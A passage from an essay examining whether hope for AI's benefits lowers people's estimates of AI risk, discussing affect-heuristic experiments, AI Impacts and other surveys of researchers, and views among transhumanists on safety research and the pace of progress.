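| Benefits are low | Risk | Down 0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | Down 1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Up 0.74 |

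People who read that the technologies had high benefits rated them as less risky, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. This is good evidence that believing in a benefit can lower perceived risk, but the drop was only about 7 per cent of the scale's range. Reading that the benefits were low did not raise perceived risk, although it should have if people were judging both benefit and risk from a single feeling.

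Bad news about risk also affected perceived benefit more than good news about benefit affected perceived risk. Yudkowsky kept hoping for AI's benefits after he became alarmed about its risks, whereas someone who reacted like these participants would have come to see the benefits as smaller.

Neither experiment established that a feeling was responsible. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may simply hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Some participants may also have made a sensible inference, because the text on the high benefits of nuclear power mentioned that it already produced a substantial share of American electricity. A reader could take this as a sign that it was fairly safe, but nobody has that kind of evidence about superintelligence.

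### From food preservatives to immortality

The participants in these experiments had little at stake, since they read about benefits to society, whereas a cryonicist hopes future technology will save his own life. He has a much stronger motive to believe the danger is small, so the effect could be larger for him. He has also had years to read about the danger, which could make the effect smaller. The experiments don't show which of these influences is stronger.

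These experiments also measured opinions minutes after people read a text, and did not test whether the change lasted. A short text can't reproduce the experience of someone who has looked forward to the singularity for thirty years and has had time to hear objections, make friends who share his hope, and build a career on it.

The results are also hard to interpret because the scale ran from "not at all risky" to "very risky", and nobody knows how to convert a drop of 0.62 points into a change in probability. A person whose rating fell by that much might have lowered her estimate of the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to 18, or from 20 to 5, and only the larger change would matter much to a decision about building superintelligence.

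Efendic and colleagues also asked their American participants about their mood. The inverse link between perceived risk and benefit was slightly stronger in people who were in a more pleasant mood. This may be relevant to the Extropians, who cultivated optimism as an attitude. But the researchers measured mood instead of changing it, so some other difference between cheerful and gloomy people could explain the result.

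The affect heuristic also does not easily explain people who expect AI either to eliminate death or to wipe out humanity. They would rate both the benefits and the risks of AI very high, and a single overall feeling about AI would not produce both ratings. Their hopes may still lower their estimates of the risk, but something else must be keeping those estimates high.

### Polls that report totals

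In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 56 per cent of AI experts expected a positive effect, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. In the survey in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), only 33 per cent of AI practitioners and 10 per cent of the public viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. In both surveys, inaccurate information was one of people's most pressing concerns.

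Practitioners are clearly more hopeful about AI than the public, but they also know more about it and often earn their living from it. Even if they are also less worried, their hope might not be the reason. Comparing the two groups also does not show whether the more hopeful people within each group worry less.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by Cybernews, an online security publication. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or higher.

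Suppose exactly 48 per cent of researchers were hopeful and 42 per cent were worried. If hope and worry were unrelated, about 20 researchers in every hundred would be both. But the same totals could arise if nobody were both, or if all 42 worried researchers were hopeful. To find out which is true, a pollster has to count how many people gave each pair of answers, or calculate the correlation between them.

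A correlation between hope and worry would not establish its cause. If hopeful people worried less, hope might have reduced worry, worry might have reduced hope, or trust in technology companies might have affected both. A correlation near zero would not rule out an effect of hope either, because belief in powerful AI can raise both hope and worry, which could hide any reduction in worry that hope causes.

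### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, provides a more useful comparison. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question was about the long-run effect on humanity of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the worst.

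In 2023, 68 per cent of the researchers thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, so about a third of all the researchers held both views. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

AI Impacts concluded that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". For the optimists, "often" would be more accurate than "usually", since slightly more than half of them gave the worst outcome less than a 5 per cent chance.

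Working roughly from the published figures, at least 54 per cent of the researchers who were not optimists gave the worst outcome a chance of 5 per cent or more, compared with 48 per cent of the optimists. The median answer was 5 per cent, so at least half of all the researchers answered 5 per cent or more. Optimists who did so made up about 33 per cent of the sample, so at least another 17 per cent of the sample must have been non-optimists who did so. Non-optimists made up 32 per cent of the sample in total.

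So optimists were somewhat less likely to see a serious danger, but this doesn't show that hope distorted their judgement. The five probabilities had to add up to 100, so anyone who gave more to the good outcomes had less left for the bad ones. The question also measured how likely people thought a good future was, not how much they wanted it.

The latest survey round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports a final sample of 1,580 researchers. The median answer to a question about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024.

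The average rose much less than the median, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People like to answer in round numbers, so the median can double if a modest share of them choose 10 instead of 5. The respondents were also not all the same in both years, so comparing the rounds can't show whether individual researchers became more worried.

Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite. This seriously limits what the survey can show about hope, because the people whose judgement matters most are those like Amodei, who have very large hopes and build the most advanced systems.

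Critics also object that AI researchers have no special ability to predict the fate of humanity, which is a good reason not to treat their median estimate as the true probability. The objection matters less here, because even inaccurate estimates can show whether hopeful people think differently from others.

### Asking the transhumanists

No published survey of transhumanists, LessWrong readers, effective altruists or cryonics members seems to compare people's hope for a longer life with their own estimates of AI risk. Even with the World Transhumanist Association's 1,100 respondents, such a comparison would be imprecise, because nearly everyone who joins such a group is hopeful. If 95 per cent of the respondents wanted to live far beyond the normal lifespan, only 55 would not, and the margin of error for those 55 would be as much as 13 percentage points.

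A better survey would measure how strong the hope is. It could ask members how much money they had spent on life extension, whether they had signed up for cryonics, and when. It would also need to ask how likely they think disaster is, so that researchers could separate people who think AI is safe from people willing to take a large risk.

People who choose to attend an event or join a group can also have very different fears from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate of the probability of human extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 per cent, three times the average among AI researchers who answered a similarly worded question in 2023. A survey of that audience would be a poor guide to how often hopeful people in general become worried.

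If the same people are asked twice, however, stable differences between them, such as their politics or temperament, can't by themselves explain why their answers change. This design could test Wood's idea that progress against ageing would make people less willing to gamble on AI. Members of a longevity group could estimate AI risk, and say how much risk they would accept, before and after hearing the results of a mouse trial. A second group that heard unrelated news would show how much the answers change anyway.

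### Stated risk and support for safety

The experiments on the affect heuristic measured only ratings of risk and benefit. They don't show whether reading about benefits makes people want less regulation or less spending on safety, so they provide no direct evidence for the complacency charge that hope reduces effort on safety.

Hope can lower people's estimates of AI risk, which would normally be a reason to spend less on prevention, but it also makes them think more is at stake. Suppose a research programme would cut the risk from AI by a tenth. That is a reduction of two percentage points for someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent, but only half a point for someone whose hopes have lowered her estimate to 5 per cent. The second person will value the programme as highly as the first if she thinks four times as much is at stake. A very hopeful person could therefore underestimate the danger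 and still want more safety research than less hopeful people do.

AI researchers' estimates of risk can be only loosely related to their policy preferences. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or a similar disaster, when the answers to three versions of the question were combined. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, 34 per cent chose slower, 34 per cent faster and 29 per cent the current pace. If these figures describe the same population, at least 17 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster but did not choose a slower pace.

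Support for more safety research was much wider, at 72 per cent in 2024, so at least 6 per cent must have wanted both more safety research and faster progress. That support had hardly changed from 70 per cent in 2023, while the median estimate of the chance of disaster had doubled, although support for "much slower" progress rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

People can also want to slow AI down for reasons largely unrelated to extinction. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40 per cent of the researchers wanted slower development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. These two groups together outnumber those who gave a catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance, if Alliancy's "more than four in ten" means a little over 40 per cent. When it came to the next ten years, 37.9 per cent of the researchers saw malicious use as the main danger, and others worried most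 about the concentration of power or damage to institutions.

Not everyone who would like AI development to slow down wants a government to enforce it. A survey that asked only about regulation would make Max More look less cautious than he is, because he prefers liability law.
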